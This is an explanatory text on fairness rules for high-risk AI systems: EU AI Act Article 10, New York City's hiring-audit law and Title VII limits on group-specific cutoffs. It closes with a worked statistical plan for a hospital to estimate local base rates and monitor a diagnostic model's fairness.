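The AI Act's data requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 10(4), in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data sets to take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is intended to be used, as far as its purpose demands. Article 10(3) also requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on.

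A company that trained a diagnostic model only at site 1 would have trouble showing that its data suit site 2, where the disease is more common in group a and rarer in group b. Base rates are an obvious statistical property of a group, though Article 10 doesn't mention them.

The wording still allows pooling. Suppose the company trains on equal numbers of records from both hospitals and describes the setting as hospitals in that country. The pooled base rates are 40% in group a and 25% in group b, which match neither hospital's rates. Article 10(3) allows data sets to have the required properties in combination. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must also presume that a system meets the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting its setting. The protection for patients at site 2 depends on how narrowly a provider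 must define the setting, which neither article specifies.

Using data that fit the setting doesn't guarantee that a model meets any particular definition of fairness either. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them, but it sets no limit on gaps between groups. Even if a provider tested the shadow classifier entirely on patients from site 2, the classifier would still violate demographic parity there.

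No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. The amendments left paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 10 unchanged.

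The duties in Article 10 fall on the provider. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26*, in its text of May 2026, gives deployers lighter duties. They must monitor the system according to its instructions, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital could satisfy that duty with well-taken X-rays of its usual patients and still have base rates that the provider never considered.

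### Results from other employers

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate.

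The city describes these calculations as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the four-fifths rule in those guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The city's own rule requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule compare selection rates, so they measure demographic parity and don't use the label. Suppose two employers use the same tool to find qualified applicants. At both, it selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group. At the first employer, 30% of the applicants in each group are qualified, so the tool selects 31% of each group and the impact ratio is 1. At the second, 50% of applicants from group a and 20% from group b are qualified, so the tool selects 45% of group a and 24% of group b.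 The impact ratio is then 0.53, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the tool and its error rates are the same.

If the second employer has never used the tool, the city's rule lets it start by relying on the first employer's audit. Once it has used the tool and needs a new audit, it can rely on other employers' data only if it also gives the auditor its own. The auditor may pool the records, however, which makes this requirement weaker than it seems. If the first employer has nine times as many applicants from each group, the pooled selection rates are 32.4% and 30.3%, and the ratio is 0.94. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer with enough records for its own audit may still choose a pooled one, so the second employer could publish a ratio of 0.94 instead of 0.53.

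Pooling is justified because many employers have too few applicants for a meaningful audit. Even in the city's example of a pooled audit, only 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of them, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. To address both small samples and differences between employers, an auditor could publish the employer's own ratio next to the pooled one, with a margin of error for each.

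For tools that score applicants, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In another of the city's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of the same people could see a much lower ratio, about 0.65 if the scores of both sexes follow bell curves of the same width.

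The city has enforced the law weakly so far. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may be changing, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a data analysis division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

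Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use since January 1, 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt. An employer accused of discrimination there would have to defend its own decisions, and another employer's good audit would probably not help it much.

### Separate thresholds for each group

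Some local corrections, such as Asiaee and Aryan's, need a separate threshold for each group, which is illegal in US hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The second employer therefore can't raise its ratio of 0.53 by lowering the threshold for group b. It could choose another tool or drop a requirement that the job doesn't need. It could also train a model on reweighted data, as Roh and colleagues do, so that the finished model applies one rule to everyone. It is less settled whether the ban covers such training methods.

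Different cutoffs for different groups are easier to justify in medicine. Laboratories, for example, use different normal ranges for hemoglobin in women and men, and a hospital can defend such a difference on biological grounds. It would have more trouble defending a threshold it lowered for one racial group solely to equalize positive predictions, and laws against discrimination apply to hospitals too.

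In the EU, the recent amendments widened access to the data that such corrections need. A new provision, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, replaces a narrower one in Article 10(5). It allows providers and deployers to process specially protected data, such as race or health data, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. Deployers are not required to do this. Sex and age aren't specially protected data, but a diagnosis is health data, so even an audit by sex may involve specially protected data if it uses diagnoses.

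The conditions make some methods for measuring dependence awkward to use. Organizations must delete the data once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, so they may have to collect new data for a later check. Under this provision, they also can't pass the data to other parties, so small hospitals can't pool patient records by race. Sharing only the total for each combination of group and label would be easier, if the totals are large enough that nobody can identify a patient from them.

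Article 4a covers the use of data, not what an organization may do with the result. A hospital may be allowed to record race to measure a gap, but whether it may apply a different threshold to each race depends on equality law.

### An order of work for a hospital

A hospital can do much of the work before it uses a model on anyone. It should first choose a notion of fairness for its merits, not for how well it transfers. If the worst outcome is a missed disease, equal true positive rates are a natural choice. If a positive result leads to a risky biopsy, the hospital may care more about predictive parity, because a group with a lower predictive value undergoes more needless biopsies for each case found. An employer in New York has to publish selection rates whichever notion of fairness it prefers.

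The next task is to estimate the local base rates. Suppose the hospital confirms the diagnoses of 500 randomly chosen patients from each group and finds that 30% of group a and 20% of group b are ill. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/500) ≈ 0.027.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points, so the true difference probably lies between 5 and 15 points. This range rules out equal base rates like those at site 1. With only 50 patients from group b, the margin would be about 12 points, and the hospital couldn't rule them out. Halving the margin requires four times as many patients.

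The hospital also has to check which part of the process has stayed the same. For an X-ray model, it should check whether the scanners, the stage of illness at which patients arrive and the way doctors record diagnoses match those where the model came from. For a questionnaire that predicts later illness, it should check whether people with the same answers run the same risk in both places. The independence tests that Schrouff and colleagues used can reveal differences but can't prove there are none.

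The hospital can then predict the gaps. The table applies the base rates of 30% and 20% to the shadow classifier and the questionnaire with two risk levels, both from earlier examples. The calculations assume that the classifier's error rates carry over and that each questionnaire level still means the same risk.

| | X-ray, group a | X-ray, group b | Questionnaire, group a | Questionnaire, group b |
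|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked positive | 31% | 24% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 75% | 56% |

A hospital could keep the X-ray model as it is if it wants to find disease equally often in both groups, or the questionnaire if it wants positive results to be equally reliable in both. Each model meets only one of these goals, and neither meets demographic parity.

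The patients with confirmed diagnoses also provide a rougher check on these predictions. They include only about 150 ill people from group a and 100 from group b, so the margin of error on the gap in true positive rates is about 10 points if both rates are near 80%. The sample is probably large enough to detect a gap the size of the questionnaire's 19 points, but too small to rule out a gap of 5.

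If the model fails the chosen notion of fairness, the hospital can correct it where the law allows and where it has enough patients to do so reliably. It should test the corrected model on patients whose records weren't used in the correction. Correcting a model at another site before moving it is riskier, as Schrouff and colleagues showed when they moved a correction for age between intensive-care units.

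It is safer not to use the model if one group has too few patients to check the model on, if doctors miss the disease more often in one group and so leave its records unreliable, or if new equipment has changed the images and nobody can retrain the model. But the doctors who would otherwise make the decision may treat the groups less equally than the model does, so the hospital should compare the model with its current practice, using the same measure and the same patients.

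After deployment, the hospital needs to repeat these checks, especially when it changes its equipment, its referral rules or the definition of the disease. It can count positive predictions in each group without labels, so a change in those counts is the quickest warning sign. Small changes in the base rates are often due to chance. If the hospital samples 500 new patients from each group every quarter, the change in the base-rate difference from one quarter to another has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points.

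True positive rates are harder to monitor because doctors mostly follow up the patients the model flags. To estimate how much disease the model misses, they also have to examine a random sample of unflagged patients. With the X-ray model, about 5% of the unflagged patients in group b are ill, so finding 20 missed cases would take about 380 examinations.

Successful treatment can also make a good model look wrong. Suppose doctors give preventive treatment to everyone the questionnaire flags in group a but to no one in group b, and the treatment prevents half of the illness. The recorded predictive value will be 45% in group a and 90% in group b, although the underlying risks haven't changed. If an engineer responded by lowering group a's scores, its members could lose a treatment that works. To avoid this mistake, the hospital has to record who received treatment and account for it when comparing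 the groups.
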